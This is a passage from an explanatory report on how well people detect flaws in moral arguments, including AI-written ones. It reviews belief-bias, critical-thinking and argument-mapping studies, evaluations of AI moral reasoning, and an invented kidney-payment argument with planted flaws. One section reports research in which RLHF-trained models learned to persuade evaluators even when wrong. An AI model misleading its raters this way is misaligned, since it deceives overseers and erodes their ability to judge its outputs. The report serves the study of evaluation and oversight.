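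| Training | People analysed | Sensitivity | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "correct" or "incorrect" after each answer, in three of five sessions | 48 students | No reliable change | Stricter about believable conclusions |
| Instructions stressing that a merely possible conclusion is not enough | 85 students and online workers | No reliable change | Less confidence |
| Explanations with Venn diagrams for four practice arguments | 190 online workers | Lower | Stricter |

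In the feedback experiment, the students judged 16 syllogisms per session, on alternate days over two weeks. Those who received feedback accepted fewer invalid arguments over time, but their sensitivity scores did not rise, so Crane concluded that feedback had not improved their reasoning.

That conclusion may be too strong. In the last session, when nobody received feedback, the students who had received it earlier accepted fewer invalid arguments than the others and no fewer valid ones, as they would if their reasoning had improved. Sixteen arguments are too few to measure one person's sensitivity well, and each group had only 24 students, so the scores could have missed a modest gain. Any gain did not show up on a different task, though, because the two groups did equally well when they went on to judge arguments built from "if" statements.

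Crane's diagram experiment had the most discouraging result. In an earlier study by Jamie Prowse-Turner and Valerie Thompson, an instructor taught people in a group to draw syllogisms as overlapping circles and answered their questions. They became better at sorting conclusions into necessary, possible and impossible. Crane's online participants read similar explanations on a screen. On her unadjusted scores, they were then worse than untrained participants at telling valid arguments from two of the three kinds of invalid argument she used, and probably from the third as well. The four on-screen examples may have made them doubt their usual method without teaching them a new one.

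Crane's participants also found some invalid arguments much harder to reject than others. Trained and untrained people together accepted 76 per cent of the valid arguments. They accepted only 8 per cent of the invalid arguments whose conclusions contradicted the premises, but 58 per cent of those whose conclusions were possible and, according to earlier research, easy to see as possible. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for the first kind of invalid argument and 0.5 for the second. Training that focuses on contradictions therefore teaches people to do what they already can.

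Rewording the question may help more than teaching logic. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Caravona, Macchi and colleagues note that attempts to reduce belief bias have often failed, and that the successes did not replicate. They changed the instructions for a syllogism problem to make clear what the researchers wanted, and accuracy rose strongly. Their result also needs replication, and accuracy can rise because people set a better threshold for calling arguments valid, even if they are no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Still, the change is easy to make. A supervisor could replace "Is this a good argument?" with "Could someone accept every premise and still deny the conclusion?"

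### Explaining why the tempting answer is wrong

In most of these experiments, participants learned a rule or learned that they were wrong, but not what had misled them. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) say in *From bias to sound intuiting* that recent studies suggest a short explanation of the correct answer can improve people's performance on reasoning problems, though how it does so is unclear. For the bat-and-ball problem, an explanation might be that if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

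An experiment by Sylvain Moutier and Olivier Houdé, which Crane describes, suggests that people reason better when they learn why a wrong answer is misleading as well as the logic behind the right one. It used a well-known problem about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Explaining the logic did little to prevent the mistake, even after the experimenter had checked that participants understood it. They made it significantly less often when the experimenter also explained why the tempting answer was misleading and had them repeat the explanation back.

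An evaluator could learn about a flaw in the same way. For example, a trainer should explain that the argument comparing selling kidneys to selling labour is weak but appealing because both sales involve a person's own body, which makes the difference between them easy to miss.

But there is little reason to expect a participant who has learned to avoid the mistake about Linda to spot a shifted meaning in an essay. Prompts that don't depend on the type of mistake may help in more cases. Crane cites a 1984 study in which asking people to imagine the opposite possibility worked better than telling them to be unbiased. This gives some support to the self-test of imagining the same step in an argument for the other side.

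### Critical-thinking teaching in general

Critical-thinking courses usually teach people to analyse and evaluate arguments and evidence, and spend much less time on formal logic. In 2015 Philip Abrami and his co-authors pooled the research on such teaching, from primary schools to adult education. *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich, gives the average gain as 0.30 standard deviations. If test scores follow a bell curve, a student who had the teaching would outscore one who had not about 58 times in 100.

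Better-controlled studies found smaller gains. The average gain was 0.39 in studies that tested one group before and after a course, 0.33 in those with a comparison group but no random assignment, and 0.30 in true experiments. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education, and that colleges that try to build it into the whole curriculum don't necessarily produce larger gains in the long run. A company that tests its evaluators before and after a course, with no comparison group, will probably credit the course with some improvement that would have happened anyway.

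A gain of 0.30 standard deviations would be useful but modest. Suppose evaluators' d′, which measures how well they tell sound arguments from flawed ones, averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A course that produced this gain would raise the average to 1.15. If evaluators had no bias toward accepting or rejecting arguments, the share of flawed arguments they accept would fall from 31 to 28 per cent.

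### Drawing the structure of an argument

Argument mapping is a more specialised skill. Students draw a tree with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections beneath it, and group premises that only work together. They have to add any unstated premise in a box with a dashed border. Someone who maps the argument for banning boxing has to write down its missing premise about dangerous activities, and can then ask whether it is true.

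Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week Princeton seminar on argument mapping. The seminar enrolled 105 first-year students between 2013 and 2017, in classes of 15. Students worked in small groups on published philosophy, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion and Philippa Foot's essay on killing and letting die. They spent five and a half hours a week on problem sets and got detailed comments on their maps. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, most of whom had wanted a place in the seminar but not got one.

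Both groups took logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance exam at the start and end of term. The seminar students' scores rose by 2.6 questions, and the other group's by 0.5. The test is multiple choice, so becoming more suspicious of every argument would not have raised a student's score. The questions weren't about philosophy, so the skill carried over to new material.

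Cullen and colleagues report the gain as 0.71 standard deviations, more than twice the average for critical-thinking teaching, but they divide by the standard deviation of students' improvement. The seminar students had also started slightly lower, and low scorers tended to improve more. After allowing for this, their advantage was 1.5 questions. Dividing by the standard deviation of scores at the start of term, which is more usual and was 4.1 questions, gives an advantage of about 0.37.

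The students had not been assigned to the seminar at random. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull's *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study* reanalysed the data with several methods that compare similar students, and estimated the advantage at 1.4 to 1.7 questions. They calculated that an unmeasured difference could explain the result if it made some students 1.6 times as likely to take the seminar as others with the same recorded characteristics. For example, students who felt weak at reasoning may have been keener to enrol and had more room to improve.

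A marker who did not know which students had taken the seminar also graded essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a philosophy lecture course. The seminar students' essays scored higher for understanding (7.5 against 5.8) and for accuracy in presenting the arguments (6.9 against 5.5). Some of the benefit may have come from the small classes and constant feedback, because the study had no group that received equally intensive teaching without maps. It also didn't test anyone after term ended, or compare arguments whose conclusions students liked and disliked.

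The choice of test affects how good a course looks. Cullen and colleagues mention recent studies of mapping in which students gained three times as much on a popular critical-thinking test as on the law school questions. A claim that a course "improves critical thinking" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which test the students took.

### Lessons on common fallacies

Fallacy lessons teach people to recognise particular mistakes. Everyone in the experiment on authorship labels had a brief lesson, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Much better evidence comes from a semester-long course at an American university. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students who took the course with 284 students in other introductory philosophy courses.

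The course taught five rules, including these four:

- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.
- Ignore money and effort that you can't get back.
- Compare an option with its best alternative before choosing or rejecting it.

The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who blames a chocolate bar for the next day's acne, and invited the students to commit to the rule. For the rest of the semester they worked through harder cases mixed together, including ones where the rule counted against something they might want to believe. Someone who accepts that correlation doesn't prove causation may still forget it when the subject is whether capital punishment deters murder. When students made a mistake, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

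In the tests, students read a statement of facts and a conclusion, and rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one flawed item, the facts were that crime fell by 3 per cent in the two years after a law passed, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. Bishop and his co-authors also included two good arguments to detect students who had simply become sceptical. All 397 students took the test at the end of the semester. Sixteen months later, 94 of them, including 28 from the course, answered new questions.

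| Argument | Course, end of term | Others, end of term | Course, 16 months later | Others, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed: cause from correlation | 2.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Flawed: ignores return to the average | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Flawed: counts money already lost | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Flawed: ignores better alternatives | 2.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Good: causal conclusion | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
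| Good: course of action | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.3 |

The fifth rule, not to expect a run of bad luck to even out, made no measurable difference because both groups had rated that item low from the start.

Sixteen months later, students who had taken the course rated the flawed arguments about 1.9 points lower than the other students did, and the good arguments about 0.6 points lower. So they had mostly learned to tell the two apart, but they may also have become a little more suspicious of arguments in general. The test included only two good arguments, so it is hard to say how much more suspicious.

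The gains are unusually large and lasting. Bishop and his co-authors say that successful training against such biases typically produces gains of about 0.5 standard deviations, which researchers usually measure within a few weeks. They mention one exception, a set of short training videos that reduced several biases by more than a standard deviation, with the effect still there two months later.

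However, the test closely matched the teaching. It covered the same rules in the same format at every stage, with one question per rule, and one of the researchers taught the course. Students had also chosen their courses, and three quarters did not answer the later survey. The results are good evidence that people can learn to recognise a specific flaw and remember it, but much weaker evidence about whether the students would notice a flaw they had never studied.

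### Training people to judge moral arguments

None of these courses or experiments tested how well people judge moral arguments or AI-written ones. The Princeton seminar came closest, since its students mapped arguments in moral philosophy, but its final test covered other subjects. The courses also didn't measure d′ separately for arguments whose conclusions students accepted and those whose conclusions they rejected. Crane did this for syllogisms and found no training that helped with the ones whose conclusions were believable.

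Training that starts with easy cases and moves to hard ones would suit moral arguments well. Most people will agree that "Waking children at five gives them more time to study, and parents may do it, so all parents should" is a bad argument. A trainer could ask evaluators to explain why, and later show them the same step from "may" to "should" in an essay whose conclusion they favour. An evaluator who doesn't object to it there has broken a rule she already accepted, so she can't easily blame the correction on the trainer's politics. The later examples should also include good arguments, or the evaluators will learn that the right answer is always "flawed".

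An organisation needs many people or many arguments to test whether its course works. Suppose the course raises d′ from 1 to 1.15, and the organisation compares trained and untrained evaluators before and after the course. If everyone judges 20 good and 20 flawed arguments each time, it needs about 240 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. With 100 good and 100 flawed arguments, it needs about 50 people in each group.

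## How people have judged AI arguments so far

Several studies have asked people to rate moral arguments by AI systems, usually alongside arguments by people, and the AI arguments have mostly done well. But none planted flaws in the arguments and counted how many the raters found, so they don't give a d′ for AI moral arguments. They mainly show which arguments people prefer.

### Why robbery is wrong, by GPT-4 and by students

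Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from holding a man at gunpoint to eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a student the other. The researchers used GPT-4's first answer for each act, but chose the best of the explanations they had collected from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course. They didn't mention AI to participants at this stage, and only seven guessed that an AI had written some of the passages.

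For each pair, participants chose which passage or author was better in various ways, or said they had no preference. The table shows how many more times the average participant chose GPT-4 than the student.

| Quality | GPT-4's lead, out of ten pairs |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 3.0 |
| Rational | 2.4 |
| Participant agrees with it | 2.1 |
| Trustworthy | 1.5 |
| Virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fair | 1.1 |
| Compassionate | 0.0 |

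Some of this lead may come from length, since GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. Some may also come from belief bias, because participants agreed with GPT-4 more often. But participants may also have had good reasons to prefer GPT-4's passages. In the gunpoint scenario, a man hoping to get money for drugs follows a passerby and holds him at gunpoint. The student went beyond these facts by writing that the man had robbed "a hard-working person". GPT-4's passage mostly kept to the facts and described the threat as a violation of the passerby's right to safety.

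Even so, an explanation of why armed robbery is wrong is unlikely to contain a flaw that matters, because nearly every reader already accepts the conclusion and the passages were only a few sentences long. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about longer arguments on questions that divide people.

The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair. Depending on the act, 58 to 82 per cent of participants correctly identified it, and most said that word choice and length had helped them. Evaluators may therefore recognise an AI's writing even if an organisation hides the author's name, so the effects of authorship labels could persist without a label.

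A stronger test compares AI with a professional. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite a 2025 article in which Danica Dillion and her co-authors found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. This makes it less likely that AI arguments do well only because the human arguments they are compared with are careless. But perceived expertise, like perceived persuasiveness, is an impression. A rater who can't follow a proof can still say which of two mathematicians sounds more expert, but her answer isn't evidence that the proof is valid.

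### When the case has already picked out what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspected that the usual test cases are too easy because they include only the morally relevant details and use words like "steal" that make clear what is at stake. In an invented example, a ready-made case might say that Sam steals medicine because his daughter will die without it. An untidy version would also describe his morning, the shop's new sign and the price on the packet, leaving the reader to work out which details matter.

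In their first experiment, six language models and a group of lay people each answered questions about 12 published cases. The researchers kept the best lay answer for each case. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a model. They judged which answer was better at five things:

- finding the morally relevant features
- weighing them
- giving reasons why they matter
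- reaching a clear conclusion
- noticing what further information would help

No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of these. GPT-4o did best at finding the relevant features, and the study's estimates imply that judges would prefer its answer to the lay one about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 586 new judges and 12 new cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's win rate against lay people fell from about 53% to about 41%, and GPT-4o no longer had a significant lead. No model differed significantly from lay people at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

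The models may have done better in the first experiment because the published cases were in their training data. The judges also differed, as most of the first group lived in North America and most of the second in Britain. The models are now old, and newer ones may handle untidy cases better. The result still shows that how highly judges rate an AI can depend on how much of the problem the case description has already sorted out. It also gives some evidence that ordinary judges notice when an answer overlooks something, at least when they can compare it with another answer.

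In the second experiment, the judges did not rate professional philosophers' answers significantly higher than lay answers on any of the five questions. Kilov and colleagues take this to suggest that lay people reasoned about as well as philosophers on these cases. But the philosophers' answers may have been better in ways the judges couldn't see. If so, the same judges could also miss flaws in an AI's answer.

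The judges' agreement with one another doesn't settle the matter. On average, about 73 per cent of the judges in each comparison sided with the majority. If eight people choose at random between two answers, the majority will contain about 64 per cent of them on average. The judges therefore agreed only a little more than they would have by chance, and they could have done so because they all responded to the same cue.

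### Checklists written by philosophers

Researchers need a standard other than people's preferences to judge whether AI moral arguments are good. For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues had 53 people with training in moral philosophy write checklists for 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked to show they care. Each checklist has at least 20 items, such as considerations a good answer should mention or advice it should avoid. An AI judge then decides which items an answer satisfies.

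The researchers mainly scored the models' "thinking", the text a model produces before its final answer, though for some companies' models they had only a summary of it. The 14 models satisfied 81 per cent of the items on avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those on logical process, which cover whether the text explains how the considerations bear on each other. (The article's text gives 41.5 per cent, but its results for the individual models average 47.9.) A model's score was almost unrelated to its standing on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The estimate is rough because there were so few models, but it gives no sign that the models people prefer reason better about moral questions.

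Good reasoning can leave out much of what a checklist covers, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is bad. When experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each, their answers averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. These scores weight the items by importance, so they can't be compared directly with the models' percentages.

Zhu and Lazar argue that the test underestimates the models. Lazar also co-wrote *Discerning What Matters*, which is on the other side of this dispute. For 100 of the dilemmas, he and Zhu had models write a checklist, as the philosophers had, and used an AI judge to see how much of the human checklist appeared in the model's.

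| Model | Score of the model's ordinary answer | Share of the human checklist in the model's own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

This is good evidence that models can name most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant. They also named many that the philosophers had left out. Even in the 100 cases where the human checklists had the most unique points, the models' checklists had more than twice as many. But a long list is likely to include any given consideration, and listing considerations seems to be relatively easy, since the two much smaller Llama models did almost as well as the three large ones.

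Zhu and Lazar also objected that many of the human checklist items were too specific. For example, some required an answer to make a point "honestly", or to offer something both "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44 per cent of the items to be more general, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original items were probably unfair, but scores would rise even if they had been reasonable, because less demanding items are easier to satisfy. The rewrite also left AI models to decide which demands to drop. Afterwards, a very small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the new checklist hardly distinguishes between them.

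Neither checklist shows whether an argument is valid. An answer about the friend's meal could mention kindness, honesty and the reader's own comfort, then conclude, "So you should eat it." It would satisfy several items without explaining why kindness matters more than honesty here. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't detect logical fallacies or test whether a recommendation fits the argument.

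*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas and then answered critical questions about their arguments. For example, a model that argued from consequences might be asked how likely those consequences were. The models mostly defended their arguments well. When they failed, it was mainly because their reasons, even if relevant and acceptable, were not enough to support the conclusion. However, the scores came from two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were also among the nine models. The judges agreed about 90 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed, but they could share blind spots.

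### Debates that AI systems won with readers

If unsound arguments can impress readers, a ranking by readers should differ from a ranking by logic. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared two such rankings using 192 written debates on a platform called PERSUASIO. The debates were about how far the British government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine AI systems. The AI systems were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in a basic version and two more elaborate ones.

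For the readers' ranking, 3,234 people compared excerpts from different debates and said which speaker's arguments were more persuasive. Across 9,702 judgements, the nine AI systems took the top nine places. The platform also recorded who won each debate, and the "logical" ranking is based on these results. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. A student came first in this ranking, and the two systems that readers found most persuasive came 13th and 14th. According to the article's text, humans took six of the top ten places, but its list of rankings shows five.

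Robinson and colleagues conclude that AI systems' fluency doesn't reliably come with sound logic. That may be true, but their logical ranking is weak evidence for it, for these reasons:

- The AI debaters judged for themselves whether they had lost. A model that readily admits defeat would rank low even if it argued well, and a stubborn one would rank high.
- Mistral Medium's basic version came second, but it never debated a human.
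- There was only one topic, and some students said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions.
- The researchers ran no significance tests, so some of the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.
- The models are older than those now in use.

Even a perfect record of who conceded would not show whose arguments were valid, because a debater who gives up a claim after recognising a good objection loses, while one who repeats a bad argument until time runs out gets a draw.

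The readers' ranking is more robust. Individual readers agreed little with one another (0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the overall order was nearly the same for men and women, and for left-leaning and centrist readers. The readers were not asked about logic and saw only four turns of each debate, so their preference for the AI systems would be a mistake about logic only if somebody used their votes to decide who had reasoned best. The ranking measures how persuasive the debaters seemed, not whether readers changed their minds, although AI systems have also out-persuaded expert debaters in experiments that measured attitudes.

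### Credit for invented references

In a smaller study, readers gave credit for evidence that did not exist. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) had 129 students at a Chinese university rate the logic of two texts on why Chinese children lack critical thinking skills. A student had submitted both as versions of the same paper, one he wrote himself and one he generated with Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan model. The AI text cited research that the model had made up.

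Seventy students (54 per cent) rated the human text higher, 33 (26 per cent) rated the AI text higher, and the rest rated them equally. Those who preferred the AI text praised its concrete evidence and the studies it cited. Cun and colleagues don't say how many students mentioned the invented studies. The result may not generalise, because the study used only one pair of texts.

Before rating the texts, 80 of the students had a half-hour lecture on logical argument. They rated the human text lower than the other students did (3.78 against 4.20 out of 5), but the AI text about the same (3.46 against 3.56). The classes differed in other ways, so the lecture may not explain the lower rating. A lecture on logic could hardly have helped them spot the invented references, because that requires looking them up.

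### What happens when ratings become the target

Mistakes in people's ratings also affect the models that companies train on those ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied this training using questions with known answers and programming tasks. They found that training on an imperfect measure of quality taught models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

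They also trained models only on whether the answers were correct, and this had fewer side effects. The models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell, so it was a poor guide to the improvement. On the question-answering task, evaluators often said they were unsure because the explanations were not convincing.

An invented example shows how ratings can hide the problem. A model writes 100 moral arguments, 50 of them flawed. Its evaluators accept 69 per cent of the good arguments and 31 per cent of the flawed ones, or 50 in all. After training, they accept between 59 and 60. The model may now write only 25 flawed arguments, or it may still write 50 but have made them appealing enough that evaluators accept half of them. The company would see the same rise in approval either way, but in the second case its evaluators' d′, which measures how well they tell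 good arguments from flawed ones, would have fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The 2024 study tested the models and training methods of its time, so it can't show how often current models mislead people in this way. But in the 2025 political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, selecting replies for persuasiveness also made open-source models slightly less accurate.

Wen and colleagues could reward correct answers because their tasks had an answer key. Moral questions have none, so a company that wants to reward good moral arguments has to rely on something else, such as checklists or people who look for flaws. If those people notice a factual error more easily than a shift in a word's meaning, training will remove more of the factual errors than of the shifts in meaning.

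## Which flaws in an AI moral argument evaluators are likely to miss

Nobody seems to have planted flaws in AI moral arguments and counted how many people find them, so predictions about which flaws evaluators will miss have to come from experiments on other texts.

### An argument for paying kidney donors

This invented passage of about 150 words imitates a language model asked to defend payment. It contains five planted flaws.

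> Every year, thousands of patients die waiting for a kidney that a healthy stranger could spare. Paying donors would undoubtedly end this shortage. Critics worry about coercion, but payment would be entirely voluntary because nobody would force anyone to sell. A voluntary decision deserves respect because it expresses what a person truly wants for her own life. Daniel, a bus driver with two small daughters, sold a kidney. With the money he cleared his debts, kept the family home and, for the first time in years, slept through the night. He says he would do it again. Somewhere, a stranger who had spent three years on dialysis went back to work. Their story shows that payment transforms the lives of donors and patients. A just transplant system must save lives and respect people's choices. Paying donors does both, so it is just and the law should allow it.

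Many readers already accept the conclusion. *Sacred Values?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2015) reports that 52 per cent of 3,417 US residents surveyed supported payments for organs, and that information about the possible benefits of a regulated system raised support to 71 per cent. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elías, Lacetera and Macis, 2019), a later survey of 2,666 residents, found that opinion on kidneys was strongly polarised. Many people supported or opposed payment however many transplants it might add, while about 18 per cent would switch to supporting it if the gain were large enough. Belief bias could therefore affect perhaps half of American evaluators from the start. The opening sentences about lives lost may persuade a few more before they reach the reasoning.

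The claim that payment would "undoubtedly" end the kidney shortage is a prediction about a policy that very few countries have tried. Some people who now donate a kidney for free might stop if others were paid. The word "undoubtedly" hides this uncertainty, and it may also discourage evaluators from checking the claim, as the confident advisers did in the weight-guessing experiment. Evaluators who know little about transplants and have many arguments to judge are most at risk. They can cross out "undoubtedly" and ask what evidence supports the rest of the sentence.

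In the argument about selling a kidney, "voluntary" changes meaning between two neighbouring sentences. In the first it means that nobody forces the seller, and in the second it means that the decision expresses what she truly wants. Someone who sells a kidney to avoid eviction may be acting voluntarily only in the first sense. Because the word stays the same, the sentences read as one thought, and each is easy to accept by itself. A conscientious evaluator who checks them one at a time could therefore miss the shift as easily as a careless one. To catch it, she would have to write out the assumption that connects them, which is that a decision nobody forces on a person expresses what that person truly wants for her own life. That assumption is false, since people often do things they hate because the alternatives are worse.

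Daniel's story shows at most that one sale turned out well, yet the writer draws a conclusion about donors in general. The story also undermines the claim about voluntary decisions, because Daniel was in debt and might have lost his home. A reader absorbed in Daniel's relief may miss both problems.

It isn't clear how often people miss a generalisation like this one. Participants in the authorship-label experiment by Nahar and colleagues were fairly lenient towards hasty generalisations, although they were less confident about those ratings. But the people who judged emotional fallacies for Chen and colleagues found faulty generalisations the least convincing of the five types. Chen and colleagues took their examples from teaching materials, while Nahar and colleagues used comments on news articles, so the mistake may be easier to see in textbook form. An evaluator can test Daniel's story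 by inventing its opposite: "Consider Marek, a warehouse worker who sold a kidney, was back in debt within two years and can no longer lift heavy boxes." If Marek's story doesn't settle the question, Daniel's doesn't either. She should also check whether Daniel is a real person.

The step to the conclusion is invalid. The writer says that a just system *must* save lives and respect choices, which makes these two things necessary for justice but not sufficient. The mistake is easier to see in another argument: "A fair exam must start on time and cover the syllabus. Yesterday's exam did both. So it was fair." The exam could still have been unfair if the teacher had sold the answers to one pupil. A charitable reader could add the premise that any system which saves lives and respects choices is just, but a system that sold every kidney to the highest bidder could do both, and few people would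 call it just. Evaluators who favour payment are most likely to miss the flaw, because they already agree with the conclusion.

The writer also leaves out a serious objection. Most sellers would probably be poor, so poor people would bear most of the risks of surgery, and if patients paid directly, rich patients would get most of the benefit. Participants in Elías and colleagues' study especially rejected direct payment by patients, which they thought unfair. Supporters of payment often respond by proposing that a public body pay for the kidneys and allocate them by medical need. Leaving out the objection is a flaw because both sides think it is relevant. The sentence about coercion makes the omission harder to notice, because a writer who answers one objection seems to have considered the others.

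### Why missing objections may be hardest to notice

An evaluator can point to the words "undoubtedly" and "voluntary", to Daniel's story, and to the sentence that begins "It is therefore just". But the text contains no hint of the objection about poverty, so she has to think of it herself and won't find it by reading more slowly.

The best evidence that people overlook missing information comes from Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*. They gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another school or stay separate and hope for rain. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side.

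| | Both sides | Only arguments for merging | Only arguments for staying separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended merging | 55% | about 88% | about 23% |
| Felt able to make a good decision (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

People who had read one side also rated their information as adequate as the control group did, and they were more confident in their recommendation, at 0.71 on average compared with 0.65. People in every group said they still had some questions about the school, but those who were missing half the arguments had about as many as the rest. An evaluator therefore can't tell from her wish to know more whether the writer has left out something important.

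Some participants then read the other side's arguments. About two thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough changed theirs to bring the share who recommended merging close to the control group's. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected first impressions to be harder to reverse. People were apparently willing to use the missing arguments once they had them, so the problem was mostly that they hadn't looked for them.

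Marketing researchers have studied a similar failure, called omission neglect. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* says that people tend to judge by the information in front of them, and that a cue that something may be missing helps, though someone has to think to give it.

This evidence only partly supports the prediction. The school was fictional, so participants couldn't have known the missing arguments. An evaluator who has heard debates about selling organs may well remember the objection about poverty. Participants also had to make a decision, whereas an evaluator has to judge an argument's quality, which may make her more critical. Kilov and colleagues' judges also seemed to notice some omissions when they compared two answers. Nobody has tested whether the same evaluators miss omissions more often than invalid steps or shifts in meaning, so the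 claim that omissions are hardest to catch is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

### Which predictions researchers have tested

The evidence for the other four predictions also varies. None of it comes from moral arguments that an AI wrote from scratch.

| Flaw | What would hide it | Status of the prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful premise stated as certain | Expressed confidence | Shown with AI text | Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive AI answers (Hosking and colleagues), but the topics were not moral |
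| One vivid case generalised | Absorption and emotion | Partly shown with AI text | Anecdotes that AI added to fallacies made them harder to name (Chen and colleagues), but the five fallacies were pooled |
| Invalid step to a welcome conclusion | Belief in the conclusion | Shown only with human text | People accepted most invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions (Evans and colleagues) |
| Serious objection left out | Nothing on the page signals it | Shown only with human text | People who read half the arguments felt as well informed as people who read them all (Gehlbach and colleagues) |
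| Shift in the meaning of a word | Ease of reading | Inferred | Neither Nahar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included this flaw |

The status column doesn't rank the flaws by how often people miss them. Belief bias has by far the most evidence. The experiments used text written by people, but there is little reason to think an invalid step is easier to see when an AI writes it. The prediction about "voluntary" is the weakest, because readers may be quite good at noticing when a word's meaning shifts, particularly a word that people often argue about.

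### What gets through a filter

Suppose an organisation keeps only the arguments its evaluators accept. The table uses the average acceptance rates from the 1983 belief bias experiments to show how many valid and invalid arguments it could keep. It assumes 100 of each for each kind of conclusion.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments accepted | 89 | 56 |
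| Invalid arguments accepted | 71 | 10 |
| Share of accepted arguments that are invalid | 44% | 15% |

Before filtering, half the arguments were invalid. If evaluators believe the conclusions, the filter reduces that share only to 44 per cent, so their approval is very weak evidence that an argument is valid. Their approval is much stronger evidence if they doubt the conclusions.

These shares depend on how many arguments are invalid to begin with. If only 10 per cent were, then after filtering about 8 per cent of the arguments with believable conclusions would be invalid, and about 2 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. The filter would still remove few of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

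A second evaluator helps more if she disagrees with the first about the conclusion. If one believes it and the other doubts it, their mistakes are independent, and an argument passes only when both accept it, then about 50 of the 100 valid arguments and 7 of the 100 invalid ones would pass. About 12 per cent of the accepted arguments would therefore be invalid. That share would be 15 per cent with the doubter alone and 39 per cent with two believers, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the doubter.

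These figures all come from studies of syllogisms, so applying them to moral arguments is an extrapolation. The 1983 participants were 120 students who judged a few short forms of argument, and the invalid arguments all had conclusions that were compatible with their premises. A moral essay has more places where readers can find a flaw, but also more material that can hide one.

The 15 per cent figure for unbelievable conclusions is also less certain than the 44 per cent figure for believable ones. If evaluators had the nearly equal d′ values from the 2018 meta-analysis (0.62 and 0.67) but the criteria implied by the 1983 rates, about 45 per cent of the accepted arguments with believable conclusions would be invalid, and about 31 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. Accepted arguments would still be more likely to be invalid when their conclusions were believable, but evaluators who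 doubt a conclusion would be a less reliable safeguard than the original figures suggest.

### Rejecting good arguments for unwelcome conclusions

The same evaluators also make the opposite mistake. In the 1983 experiments, people rejected 44 per cent of the valid arguments when they doubted the conclusion, compared with 11 per cent when they believed it. Someone who opposes payment for kidneys might therefore reject this argument:

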